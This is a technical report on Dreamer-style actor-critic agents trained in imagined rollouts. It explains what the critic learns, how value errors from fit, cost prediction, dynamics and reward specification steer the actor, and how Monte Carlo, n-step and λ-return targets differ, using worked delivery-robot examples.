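# Actor-critic agents trained on imagined trajectories: what the critic learns and how its value errors steer the actor

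## The agent's parts and the cost it minimises

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, without being shown the correct action. It acts, receives a number that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to get higher numbers later. In model-based reinforcement learning, the program also learns to predict how its surroundings respond, so it can practise on those predictions instead of in the real surroundings. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019.

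A Dreamer agent has three learned parts. A world model generates short imagined futures. A critic estimates the cost beyond the point where an imagined future stops. An actor picks the actions, and training pushes it towards those with a low predicted cost according to the world model and critic together. The actor learns only from these predictions, so errors in them can affect the agent's behaviour.

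### States, actions and costs

One example of an agent is a robot that carries parcels across a town and makes one decision per second. Its *state* describes its situation, including its position, speed, battery charge and any cyclist coming up on the left. An *action* is what it does next, such as braking or steering a few degrees. After each action, a formula the designers wrote assigns a *cost*, a number the agent should keep low. A second on the road might cost 1 and a collision 1,000.

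In practice no sensor shows the whole situation. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving*, give a simulated car a front-camera image and five numbers about its motion and controls at each step. Their world model condenses the history of these inputs into an internal code, which serves as the state.

Costs arrive one step at a time, and what counts is their sum. Reinforcement learning usually shrinks later costs by a *discount factor* γ, a number just below 1, for every step that separates them from the present. The *cumulative cost* from step t onward is then

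$$C_t = c_t + \gamma c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 c_{t+2} + \dots$$

Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no natural end, and it sets how far ahead the agent looks. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) sets the discount factor γ to 0.997 for DreamerV3. At that value, a collision 333 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as one now.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. In these agents, the policy is a neural network called the *actor*. It outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the agent samples its next action from that distribution.

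The *critic* is another network. Given a state s, it outputs $\hat V(s)$, a prediction of the average cumulative cost from s onward if the current actor keeps acting. The correct prediction therefore changes when the actor changes. For example, the cumulative cost from a spot beside a busy road is lower on average once the actor has learned to wait at crossings.

The *world model* takes a state and an action and predicts the next state, the cost of that step, and whether the episode (for example, one delivery) continues. A chain of these predictions, with the actor choosing every action, is an *imagined rollout*, and its number of steps is the *imagination horizon* H. The robot can collide with imagined cyclists without hurting anyone, but the costs in a rollout are also predictions and can be wrong.

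### Cost as negative reward

Most papers use reward, which the agent maximises. This report uses cost, which is reward with the sign flipped, so lower is better. In the driving study by Li and colleagues, for example, the reward increases with progress along the lane and drops by 40 if the car crashes or leaves the road. Expressed as cost, progress lowers the total and a crash or leaving the road adds 40.

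The switch from reward to cost causes the most confusion with words for error. For example, the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), which uses the standard notation, has a section called "reducing overestimation bias". That bias makes a state look better than it is, which here means that the network predicts too little cost.

| In reward terms | In cost terms |
|---|---|
| reward r, high is good | cost c = −r, low is good |
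| return (discounted sum of rewards) | cumulative cost, with the opposite sign |
| value of a state | expected cumulative cost from that state, with the opposite sign |
| overestimated value | underestimated cost, or an optimistic error |

### Why the agent needs a critic

Imagined rollouts are short. DreamerV3 imagines 16 steps at a time, and the driving agent of Li and colleagues imagines 15. If every step had the same cost, the first 16 would account for under 5% of the discounted total at γ = 0.997. The critic's prediction at the last imagined state estimates the rest, which falls after the rollout ends.

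Suppose the delivery robot can take an alley at a cost of 0.5 per second or the main road at a cost of 1. Over 16 one-second steps, the discounted costs are 7.8 for the alley and 15.6 for the road. But the alley ends at a flight of stairs, where a good critic predicts a remaining cost of 60, compared with 40 from the point the robot would have reached on the road. Discounting these predictions over the 16 steps and adding them gives totals of 65.0 for the alley and 53.8 for the road, so the road is better. Without the critic, the actor would ignore all costs after the 16 steps and learn to prefer the alley.

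The robot's choice depends heavily on the critic. If the critic had predicted a cost of 45 from the foot of the stairs, the alley's total cost would have been 50.7 and the robot would have taken it. That single optimistic error of 15 is larger than the difference in cost that the rollout contained.

Longer rollouts would leave less of the future for the critic to estimate, but mistakes would accumulate because each imagined step starts from the previous prediction. *Ego-Dynamics-Augmented World Model for Autonomous Driving with Zero-Shot Cross-Embodiment Adaptation* (2026) says of its own driving agent that if the model cannot anticipate some part of the dynamics, nothing later in the rollout can recover it. Unlike a real trajectory, an imagined one receives no new observations after its starting point. A longer rollout therefore relies less on the critic and more on the world model, and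 it takes more computation.

### Training an actor and searching over plans

DreamerV3 uses its critic only during training. When the agent acts, it samples each action from the actor after one pass through the network, with no lookahead. The critic's value estimates, including any errors, therefore affect the agent's actions only through the weights the actor learned in training.

Other agents also use the critic when choosing actions. *TD-MPC2* (2023) describes a controller for continuous movements that plans at every decision. It simulates short action sequences in the world model and scores each one by adding the predicted rewards to the critic's estimate of the reward after the last step. The controller carries out the start of the best plan and then plans again. MuZero, DeepMind's program for board games and Atari, also plans with a value network. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) groups it with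 TD-MPC2 because both train that network on states predicted by the model. Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence, which uses the term cost instead of reward, also includes a critic that helps score imagined plans.

The two uses can overlap. In the robot controller of *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), an actor proposes candidate plans, but a planner makes the final choice after improving them with terminal scores from a group of critics. Each score is the average of the values from two critics drawn at random.

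For the study of critic error, planners and trained actors differ mainly in how soon a correction to the critic changes their behaviour. A planner uses the critic afresh at each decision, so a correction takes effect at once. A trained actor has already learned from the error and keeps acting on it until further training removes it, even if the critic has since been corrected. The following sections deal mainly with trained actors, and results from planners are labelled.

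### From Dyna to Dreamer 4

Training inside a learned model is older than deep learning. Sutton (1990), in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, described programs that learn alternately from the world and from a learned model of it. One of them, Dyna-AHC, found its way through a navigation task and already had a critic (AHC stands for "adaptive heuristic critic"). *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting* (Sutton, 1991) describes learned world models as "ofttimes incorrect". Its agent acts without planning between perception and action, as Dreamer does now.

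David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea to modern networks and pixel images in *World Models* (2018). Their agent learned to play VizDoom, a research environment made from the shooter Doom, inside its own model, and then played in the actual environment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the design to a 1990 paper by Schmidhuber and identifies the toolkit as the new part of the 2018 version. The 2018 agent had no critic. In the conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained the policy by evolution, a method that tries many variants and keeps those that score well.

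The first Dreamer, introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), added a critic to this setting. It starts imagined trajectories from states in the agent's past experience and trains the actor on multi-step predictions that include a learned value. DreamerV3 (2023) handled more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters. It was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human data, and every agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps of play.

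In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained Dreamer 4 on a harder version of the diamond task, in which the agent had 2,541 hours of recorded human play and no access to the game during training. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond. The agent first learned a world model from the recordings, then learned to imitate the players, and finally improved on their imitated behaviour through reinforcement learning in imagined rollouts. The team tested it in 1,000 episodes of 60 minutes, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory.

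Dreamer 4 obtained diamonds in 0.7% of these episodes, which is seven diamonds. No agent had managed it from offline data before. Seven successes are too few to fix the rate at all precisely (a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 1.4%), so the earlier milestones are more informative:

- Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%.
- An imitation agent that started from Gemma 3, Google's pretrained vision-language model, reached the iron pickaxe in 11%.
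- OpenAI's VPT, an imitation agent trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube play, got as far as sticks, in 53% of episodes, and only occasionally picked up stone or iron by luck.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of imagination training, because the agents also differ in their networks and pretraining. To isolate it, the team compared Dreamer 4 with its own version from just before the last training phase, which had the same world model but only imitated. Imagination training raised the success rates and shortened the time to each milestone. Its advantage over the imitation agents was larger for harder milestones.

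Dreamer 4 also uses γ = 0.997, and the game runs at 20 actions per second, so the weight of a future cost falls to 37% within 17 seconds and is effectively zero twenty minutes ahead. To get as far as the diamond, the agent follows a fixed sequence of prompts during the test that leads it from one subtask to the next, with a separate reward for each of 20 tasks. The critic therefore has to estimate costs beyond the end of a rollout, but not all the way from the first tree to the diamond.

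### Where such agents are in use

Games remain the standard testing ground in 2026, and *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) still uses Atari. In robotics, *AcceRL* (2026) applies imagined rollouts to vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its workers record one real trajectory and then generate many imagined episodes starting from its frames. Some of this work has reached physical robots. The survey *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (2026) lists a 2026 workshop paper on offline model-based learning for real robots.

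The case for training driving agents on imagined trajectories is that they need less experience. Li and colleagues report that their agent, built on DreamerV3, approached a score of 200 after 80,000 interactions with its environment. PPO, a widely used actor-critic method with no world model, was still below 150 after 300,000. The environment was the MetaDrive simulator, so the agent saved simulator time. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), driving policies trained this way run as reactive agents, with no search while driving.

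Developers of leading language-model agents do not appear to train them this way. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026) names GRPO as the most common objective for large-scale agent training. GRPO compares each attempt with the average of a group of attempts and needs no critic. But projects such as *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) have begun to train language agents inside a language model that simulates their environment.

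## What imagined rollouts are and what quantity they define

A Dreamer agent's critic learns from rollouts that the world model and the actor generate together, so the meaning of its predictions depends on how they generate those rollouts. DreamerV3 is a good example because later agents reuse its procedure. For instance, *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) changed how the world model learns its states but kept DreamerV3's actor and critic training.

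### One training step of DreamerV3

While DreamerV3 acts in its environment, it records observations, actions, rewards and episode endings in a *replay buffer*, which holds up to five million time steps. Each training step draws 16 sequences of 64 consecutive time steps from the buffer. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the journal version of the DreamerV3 paper, describe what happens next:

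1. An encoder network condenses each recorded observation into a code $z_t$, and a second network keeps a running memory $h_t$ of earlier codes and actions. Together they form the *model state* $s_t = (h_t, z_t)$.
2. The actor chooses an action from the model state.
3. The world model updates its memory with that action and draws the next code from its own prediction, without an observation. It also predicts the cost and the *continuation flag* $d_t$, the probability that the episode goes on after step t. (The Dreamer papers write this flag as $c_t$, which here means cost.)
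4. The actor and the world model repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the imagination horizon.
5. The critic's weights move so that its predictions come closer to the cumulative costs computed from the rollouts. The actor's weights move so that actions which turned out cheaper than the critic had predicted become more likely.

The world model trains on the same 16 sequences. It learns to reconstruct the recorded observations and to predict the next code, the reward and the continuation flag.

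Every model state in the batch starts its own rollout (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026, *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*), which gives 16 × 64 = 1,024 start states. Hafner and colleagues give the horizon as 16 in their description of DreamerV3 and as 15 in their list of settings. The two figures agree if a rollout has 16 states, including the start, and 15 predicted transitions between them.

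One training step turns 1,024 recorded time steps into 15,360 imagined ones. On Atari games, DreamerV3 takes one training step for every 32 decisions it makes, so it makes 480 imagined decisions for each real one. The previous version, DreamerV2, started 2,500 rollouts at a time, from 50 sequences of 50 steps (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*).

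The start states come from the buffer, so earlier versions of the actor determined where the rollouts begin. The current actor chooses every action from there on. Even if the delivery robot stopped using the alley long ago, old recordings still include the alley's entrance, and rollouts that start there show what the current actor would do.

### What Dreamer 4 changed

DreamerV3 can correct its own world model. If the actor learns a trick that works only in imagination, the agent will probably try it in the real environment, the replay buffer will record the failure, and the world model will train on it. Dreamer 4 can't do this because it learns from a fixed set of recordings of human players.

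While the agent trains in imagined rollouts, Hafner and colleagues freeze the large transformer that predicts the game and update only two small networks attached to it, the actor and the critic. They found that updating the whole transformer brought small additional gains but took more computation. They also start only one rollout from each recorded context, whereas DreamerV3 starts one at every time step of a sequence. This saves memory and makes the situations in a batch more varied.

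Another small network, the *reward head*, predicts the rewards. It learns from the recordings, in which game events mark when a player completed one of the 20 tasks. DreamerV3 also predicts rewards, but its predictor keeps training on fresh experience, while Dreamer 4's reward head learns only from the recordings and must then predict rewards for imagined scenes. On the project's web page, Hafner and colleagues report that it also accurately identifies success in those scenes.

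When the team prepared the transformer for the tasks, half of the recorded sequences showed a player completing a task. They did not train the transformer to predict future frames on that half, "to avoid optimistic generations". A world model trained on so many successes would probably imagine success more often than it occurs in the game.

### What the critic receives

The critic's input is always a model state, never an observation. DreamerV3 can decode a model state back into an image for researchers to inspect, but training in imagination skips that step. The critic therefore cannot detect that a state is wrong, and it values that state like any other. Burchi and colleagues show such an error in Memory Maze, a benchmark that tests whether an agent remembers the layout of a maze. After the agent returned to its starting position, DreamerV3's world model predicted a future that did not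 match what had been there before.

The rewards in the critic's training targets are predictions, except in DreamerV3's second critic loss, which is computed on replayed sequences. This loss has a weight of 0.3, compared with 1 for the loss on imagined rollouts. Hafner and colleagues added it for environments where rewards are hard to predict. The actor trains only on imagined rollouts, as Morihira and colleagues note.

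The replayed sequences contain real costs, but older versions of the actor incurred them, so a critic trained on their sum would learn the cumulative cost of those older actors instead of the current one. DreamerV3 reduces this problem by reusing the imagined rollouts. A rollout has already started from every time step in the sequence, so each step has an estimate of the cumulative cost under the current actor. The simplest replay target for a time step is its recorded cost plus the discounted estimate for the next recorded state. The full target is a λ-return, a weighted average of such sums over one, two or more recorded steps. The longer sums include more real costs, but also more of the older actors' choices.

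Suppose the robot once clipped a kerb at a recorded cost of 20, but the world model predicts a cost of only 2 for that step. The imagined rollout from the next state gives an estimated remaining cost of 40, or 39.9 after discounting with γ = 0.997. Both one-step targets include this imagined 39.9, so the target is 2 + 39.9 = 41.9 in imagination and 20 + 39.9 = 59.9 on replay. A critic trained on these two targets alone, with weights of 1 and 0.3, would settle at their weighted average of 46.0, less than a quarter of the way from the imagination target to the replay target.

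### The quantity a perfectly trained critic would predict

Leave the replay loss aside, and suppose that the critic could train without limit on imagined rollouts from every state while the actor and the world model stayed fixed. Its prediction would converge to

$$V^{\pi}_{\hat M,\hat c}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat M,\pi}\left[\hat c_t + \gamma d_t \hat c_{t+1} + \gamma^2 d_t d_{t+1} \hat c_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s\right]$$

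where π is the current actor, $\hat M$ the world model and $\hat c$ the predicted cost. In words, this is the expected discounted cumulative cost of the current actor, in the model, under the predicted cost. The DreamerV2 paper contains the same definition in terms of reward. There Hafner and colleagues treat the world model as an environment in its own right and call it the "imagination MDP" (a Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard mathematical description of an environment in reinforcement learning).

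The value is the average cost this actor would incur from a given state, taken over the actor's random choices of action and the model's random predictions. It can be far higher than the lowest cost possible from that state. Estimating the value of a given policy is called policy evaluation, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts with the search for the best policy. A high predicted cost at a crossing can mean either that the crossing is dangerous or that the current actor handles it badly.

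The value averages over trajectories generated by the model, so a cyclist that the model never generates adds nothing to it. The costs are also predicted, so a collision counts for whatever the cost predictor outputs, even if the designers' formula assigns it 1,000. The continuation flags reduce later costs beyond the usual discounting wherever the model predicts that the episode might end.

In practice, the actor and the world model both change during training. Suppose the remaining cost at a crossing is 10 if the robot waits and 30 if it does not. When training raises the probability of waiting from 50% to 90%, the correct prediction drops from 20 to 12, and a critic that still outputs 20 overestimates the cost by 8.

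An update to the world model changes the predicted costs and transitions. It can also change the codes themselves, so that the same street corner produces a different model state from before. Burchi and colleagues showed how much this can matter by letting world models continue training during a test episode, on what the agent had just observed, in a two-dimensional version of the largest Memory Maze. DreamerV3's average score rose from 46.2 to 185.0 when the actor and critic trained along with the model, but only to 47.8 when the model trained alone. R2I, a related agent with a different memory network, scored 158.5 when only its model trained, which was lower than the 171.6 it scored with no extra training.

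Burchi and colleagues attribute the difference to an actor and a critic that could not adapt to the shifting model states. They froze both at once, so the experiment does not separate the critic's effect from the actor's. Dreamer 4 freezes the transformer during imagination training, so the model states do not shift and the critic's target changes only when the actor does.

### From the critic's output to the value the designers intended

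The designers care about a different number, namely the cumulative cost that the actor would incur in the real environment M under a cost function c* that captured everything they wanted. Even a perfectly trained critic can be far from it. To see where the difference comes from, keep the actor and the state the same and replace one ingredient at a time. The first replacement puts the cost function as written, c, in place of the predicted cost. The next puts the real environment in place of the model, and the last puts the intended cost in place of the written one. This gives

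$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat V(s) - V^{\pi}_{M,c^*}(s) ={}& \big[\hat V(s) - V^{\pi}_{\hat M,\hat c}(s)\big] && \text{fit error}\\
&+ \big[V^{\pi}_{\hat M,\hat c}(s) - V^{\pi}_{\hat M,c}(s)\big] && \text{cost-prediction error}\\
&+ \big[V^{\pi}_{\hat M,c}(s) - V^{\pi}_{M,c}(s)\big] && \text{dynamics error}\\
&+ \big[V^{\pi}_{M,c}(s) - V^{\pi}_{M,c^*}(s)\big] && \text{specification error}
\end{aligned}
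$$

The three middle values each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel (a telescoping sum). The equation therefore holds however large the errors are. A negative term is an optimistic error, and terms with opposite signs can offset each other.

*Fit error* is the gap between the critic's output and the value it is being trained to predict. It is large in a new critic. Hafner and colleagues noticed that randomly initialised networks could predict large rewards at the start of DreamerV3's training and delay learning, so they initialised the critic's output weights to zero. Researchers can estimate fit error without using the real environment by averaging the returns of many long imagined rollouts from the same state and comparing that average with the critic's output.

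*Cost-prediction error* arises when the model assigns the wrong cost to a situation, like the cost of 2 for clipping the kerb. The reported accuracy of Dreamer 4's reward head measures only this error. A reward head can correctly recognise a finished tool in an imagined scene even if those actions would never have produced the tool in the real game.

That would be a *dynamics error*, a wrong prediction of the next state or of whether the episode ends. Hafner and colleagues had a human player attempt 16 tasks inside several learned models of Minecraft. In the large version of Oasis, a model by Decart and Etched, the player completed five. After the player placed a few blocks, whole structures appeared that nobody had built. An actor trained on building tasks in such a model could learn that building walls takes almost no work. In Dreamer 4's model, the player completed 14 tasks, but items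 in the inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time, which matters for an agent whose rewards depend on obtaining items.

Wrongly predicted endings can be just as misleading. If the model predicts a 50% chance that the robot's delivery ends at a gate, when in reality it always continues, the prediction leaves out half of the cost beyond the gate.

*Specification error* remains even if the critic and the model are perfect. In DreamerV3's Minecraft task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, such as making a stick, and is penalized 0.01 for each heart of health it loses. The penalty for losing ten hearts is therefore a tenth of the reward for making the first stick, not counting the rewards the agent forgoes if it dies. This may be acceptable for a game character, but the owner of a physical robot would probably want to weight damage against progress differently.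 More data does not reveal the mistake, because the rewards and penalties recorded in the real environment come from the same formula.

### A worked example

A delivery robot is at the entrance to a plaza, and its current actor would drive it across. This example ignores discounting. The crossing takes 30 seconds, with a penalty of 1 per second, both in reality and in the model. The robot has a 2% chance of hitting a cyclist, but the model has seen few cyclists there and puts the chance at 0.5%. The written formula assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision, while the penalty predictor outputs 600. The designers would also object to the robot cutting off people in wheelchairs and would assign this an average penalty of 12 per crossing, but their formula omits it. At the entrance, the critic predicts a total penalty of 36 for the crossing.

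| Value at the plaza entrance | Calculation | Cost | Difference from the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's output | – | 36 | fit error: +3 |
| In the model, predicted cost | 30 + 0.5% × 600 | 33 | cost-prediction error: −2 |
| In the model, written cost | 30 + 0.5% × 1,000 | 35 | dynamics error: −15 |
| In reality, written cost | 30 + 2% × 1,000 | 50 | specification error: −12 |
| In reality, intended cost | 50 + 12 | 62 | – |

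The four errors add up to −26, so the critic's prediction of 36 for the plaza is 26 below the intended cost of 62. Suppose the robot could instead take a road at a cost of 45, and that the critic, the model and the formula are all correct about the road. Training then favours the plaza because 36 is less than 45, even though the plaza's intended cost is 17 higher than the road's.

Training the critic until its fit error is zero makes this worse. Its output falls to 33, and the total error grows from −26 to −29 because the fit error had offset part of the other errors. The critic now favours the plaza over the road by 12 instead of 9, which steers the actor more strongly towards the wrong choice.

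Repairing only the cost predictor would raise the perfect critic's prediction to 35. Repairing only the dynamics would raise it to 30 + 2% × 600 = 42. Both are below the road's cost of 45, so the robot would keep crossing the plaza. Repairing both would raise the prediction to 50, and the robot would take the road. With only the specification error left, however, the robot would still cross the plaza on a day when the road cost 55, even though the plaza's intended cost is 62.

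How the decomposition divides the error between dynamics and cost prediction is partly a matter of convention, because it depends on which is corrected first. Correcting the dynamics raised the prediction by 9, but the table lists a dynamics error of −15 because it corrects the cost first. Each missing collision therefore counts as 1,000 in the table, rather than the 600 used in the repair. In the opposite order, the dynamics error would be −9 and the cost-prediction error −8. The total is −17 in either order.

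Measuring the two terms separately is harder still. The third row of the table requires applying the written formula to imagined situations, which exist only as codes. For a Minecraft tool, one can decode the frames and look for it. In other cases, the code may not contain enough information to determine the cost.

### The two-hot critic and what its mean hides

DreamerV3's critic assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of values, called bins. Hafner and colleagues chose this design because they expected cumulative rewards to differ by orders of magnitude between environments and to cluster around several separate values within one. The bins are close together near zero and get farther apart away from it, with the outermost at about plus and minus 485 million. DreamerV2's critic predicted a single number and trained on the squared error.

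DreamerV3 represents a target that falls between two bins as probabilities on both, which is called a *two-hot* encoding. If neighbouring bins lie at 30 and 50, a target of 35 becomes a probability of 75% on the bin at 30 and 25% on the bin at 50, since 0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 50 = 35. The training loss compares the critic's probabilities with these. The critic's prediction is the mean of its distribution, the sum of each bin's value times its probability. The actor's training and the critic's later targets use only this mean. Dreamer 4's critic has the same two-hot output.

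Two states can have the same mean remaining cost but very different risks. Suppose the remaining cost at one street corner is always 35. At another corner it is 30 in 99.5% of cases and 1,030 in the other 0.5%, because of a collision. The mean is 35 at both, so the actor has no reason to prefer the safe corner. This is correct if the designers care only about the average cost. If they want collisions to stay below some rate regardless of savings elsewhere, the actor needs more information than the mean.

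The training loss also penalises the critic very little for errors about rare costs. Suppose the critic puts the chance of a collision at the second corner at 0.2% instead of 0.5%. Its mean drops from 35 to 32, which is a noticeable optimistic error, but the average loss rises by less than 0.002. The loss would rise by the same amount if the rare cost were 60 instead of 1,030, although the mean would then be wrong by only 0.09. Hafner and colleagues made the loss depend only on the probabilities, not on the values of the bins, so that large values would not destabilise training. As a side effect, underestimating the probability of a severe cost produces no larger correction than underestimating that of an equally frequent minor one.

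Reading out the whole distribution would not fully solve the problem, because the critic learns the distribution of its training targets, which vary less than the real outcomes. If the plaza is 100 steps away, no rollout of 15 transitions reaches the possible collision. Each rollout ends with the critic's mean prediction for the last state, which already averages the rare collision with the many safe crossings. The targets therefore lie close to that average, and the critic learns a single narrow peak there, with almost no probability on a cost near 1,000.

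## Monte Carlo, temporal-difference and mixed targets for the critic

Training adjusts the critic's weights to bring its prediction for a state closer to a *target*, a number computed from a rollout that starts in that state. The ideal target would be the average cumulative cost over all the futures that could follow under the current actor, but a rollout contains only the first few steps of one future. Reinforcement learning has several formulas for computing a target from these steps. They differ mainly in how many of the rollout's own costs they add up before using the critic's estimate for the rest.

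### One rollout, several targets

Suppose the delivery robot's world model generates three steps, from $s_0$ through $s_1$ and $s_2$ to $s_3$, with costs of 1, 0 and 2. The critic predicts a remaining cost of 5 at $s_1$, 4 at $s_2$ and 3 at $s_3$. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the episode continues after every step unless stated otherwise.

The *Monte Carlo target* is the discounted sum of all costs until the episode ends after T steps:

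$$G^{\text{MC}} = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \gamma^2 c_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c_{T-1}$$

The Monte Carlo target doesn't use the critic. If the delivery ended after the third step, the target for $s_0$ would be 1 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 2 = 2.62.

If the delivery continues after $s_3$, 2.62 is only a truncated sum, which omits all later costs. The critic predicts a remaining cost of 3 at $s_3$. If it predicted 300 because the robot had just rolled onto a railway line, the truncated sum would still be 2.62. The same omission made the alley with the stairs appear to have a low cost.

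The *one-step temporal-difference target* fills in the missing future with the critic. Cumulative cost has the property that $C_t = c_t + \gamma C_{t+1}$: the total from now on is this step's cost plus the discounted total from the next step on. The same holds for averages, so the value of a state equals the average of the first cost plus γ times the value of the next state. The true value of the next state is unknown, and the critic's prediction takes its place:

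$$G^{(1)} = c_0 + \gamma \hat V(s_1) = 1 + 0.9 \times 5 = 5.5$$

Using the critic's own prediction in its training target is called *bootstrapping*. "Temporal-difference" refers to the difference between predictions at successive times, which the critic learns from.

The substitution can also wait until a later step. The *n-step target* adds up n costs and then bootstraps:

$$G^{(n)} = c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} c_{n-1} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_n)$$

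The two-step target is 1 + 0 + 0.81 × 4 = 4.24. The three-step target is 2.62 + 0.729 × 3 = 4.807, the truncated sum of rewards plus the discounted value prediction at the end.

The three bootstrapped targets disagree because the critic's predictions do not fit this rollout. The critic predicts 5 at $s_1$, but the next cost plus the discounted prediction one step later is $0 + 3.6 = 3.6$. Either the critic is wrong or this rollout had a lower cost than average, and we can't tell which from a single rollout.

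The *λ-return* is a weighted average of all the n-step targets. For a rollout of H steps, *Dream to Control*, the paper on the original Dreamer, defines it as

$$G^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{H-1}\lambda^{n-1}G^{(n)} + \lambda^{H-1}G^{(H)}$$

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5 and three steps, the weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the λ-return is 0.5 × 5.5 + 0.25 × 4.24 + 0.25 × 4.807 ≈ 5.01. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step target and setting it to 1 gives the three-step target.

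Programs compute the λ-return backwards from the end of the rollout. Every n-step target begins with the same first cost, and what follows is either the critic's prediction for the next state or a longer target that starts there. The sum therefore reduces to

$$G^{\lambda}_t = c_t + \gamma d_t\left[(1-\lambda)\hat V(s_{t+1}) + \lambda G^{\lambda}_{t+1}\right], \qquad G^{\lambda}_H = \hat V(s_H)$$

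with $d_t$ the continuation flag. In the example:

- At $s_3$ the calculation starts from the critic's prediction, 3.
- At $s_2$ the target is 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7.
- At $s_1$ it is 0 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4.7) = 3.915.
- At $s_0$ it is 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3.915) ≈ 5.01, as before.

One backward pass gives a target for every state along the way. Only the last state gets nothing to learn from, because its target is the critic's own prediction, and Hafner and colleagues leave it out of DreamerV2's critic loss. (In the DreamerV3 paper, Hafner and colleagues print the critic's term with the index t instead of t + 1. Read literally, a state's target would then contain the prediction for that same state. The DreamerV2 paper has t + 1, as above.)

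A continuation flag multiplies the critic's value estimate in a bootstrapped target, so a flag of 0 leaves only the rewards, as in a Monte Carlo target. If the model predicts that the delivery will certainly end after the third step, the last flag is 0 and the three-step target drops to 2.62. If it predicts a 50% chance of ending, the flag is 0.5 and the target is 2.62 + 0.5 × 2.187 ≈ 3.71.

### Bias and variance

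A target has *bias* if its average over many rollouts differs from the value the critic should learn. It has *variance* if it changes from one rollout to the next.

The Monte Carlo target is unbiased under the model, but it includes the randomness of the whole future. At the risky street corner described earlier, where a rare collision raises the remaining cost from 30 to 1,030, the standard deviation of a single outcome is about 71. A hundred rollouts from this corner have a 61% chance of containing no collision, in which case they average 30 instead of the correct 35.

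The one-step target varies much less because only one cost and one next state are random, but it passes on any error in the critic's prediction for that next state. Targets differ in which states' errors they pass on and how much of each error. The table gives the error in each target of the worked example if the critic's prediction is off by 1 at a single state, or at all three.

| Target for s₀ | Value | Off by 1 at s₁ | Off by 1 at s₂ | Off by 1 at s₃ | Off by 1 at all three |
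|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated sum | 2.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One step | 5.5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Two steps | 4.24 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Three steps | 4.807 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| λ-return, λ = 0.5 | 5.01 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.83 |

The top row has zeros because the critic's errors do not affect the truncated sum. The sum is still a poor target because it leaves out all rewards after $s_3$, which causes a much larger bias unless the episode is about to end.

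An agent that learns directly from its environment needs many real interactions to average out variance. To average a thousand outcomes from one state, it must visit that state a thousand times. Stored trajectories are a poor substitute because they reflect the choices of earlier actors.

Neither problem exists inside a world model. The current actor chooses every action, and averaging a thousand imagined rollouts from the risky corner would reduce the standard deviation from 71 to about 2.2. Hafner and colleagues say they use multi-step targets in DreamerV2 because the current actor chooses the imagined actions and such targets bring reward information into the critic faster. In practice, DreamerV3 starts only one rollout from each recorded state. The averaging happens when the critic is fitted to the differing targets of many similar states.

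Full Monte Carlo targets are impractical even when rollouts take little compute. At DreamerV3's γ of 0.997, the weight of a future reward falls below 1% only after 1,533 steps, about a hundred times the length of its rollouts, and those steps have to run one after another. In *Accelerating Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State-Space World Models*, Krinner, Aljalbout and colleagues (2025) built a Dreamer-type agent for racing drones. They trained its world model on all the time steps of a sequence in parallel, which made that part of training up to ten times faster. They could not speed up imagination in the same way, because the actor needs each imagined state before it can choose the next action. Their agent keeps short rollouts and trains its critic on Dreamer's λ-return.

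### How λ and the horizon divide trust

The remaining objection to long rollouts is that the model's errors accumulate. A short rollout or a small λ is better when the critic is more accurate than the model, and a long rollout and a large λ are better when the reverse is true.

DreamerV2 and DreamerV3 both use λ = 0.95 and a horizon of 15, so their targets rely mostly on the model. The 15-step target alone has a weight of 0.95¹⁴, or 49%, while the one-step target has 5%. The weighted average is 10.7 imagined steps before bootstrapping.

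Dreamer's critic learned from the same model, so the division is not clear-cut. If the critic fitted its imagined targets perfectly at every state, it would learn the actor's expected cumulative cost in the model, whatever the λ or horizon. Lowering λ therefore cannot make the critic account for a cyclist that the model never generates.

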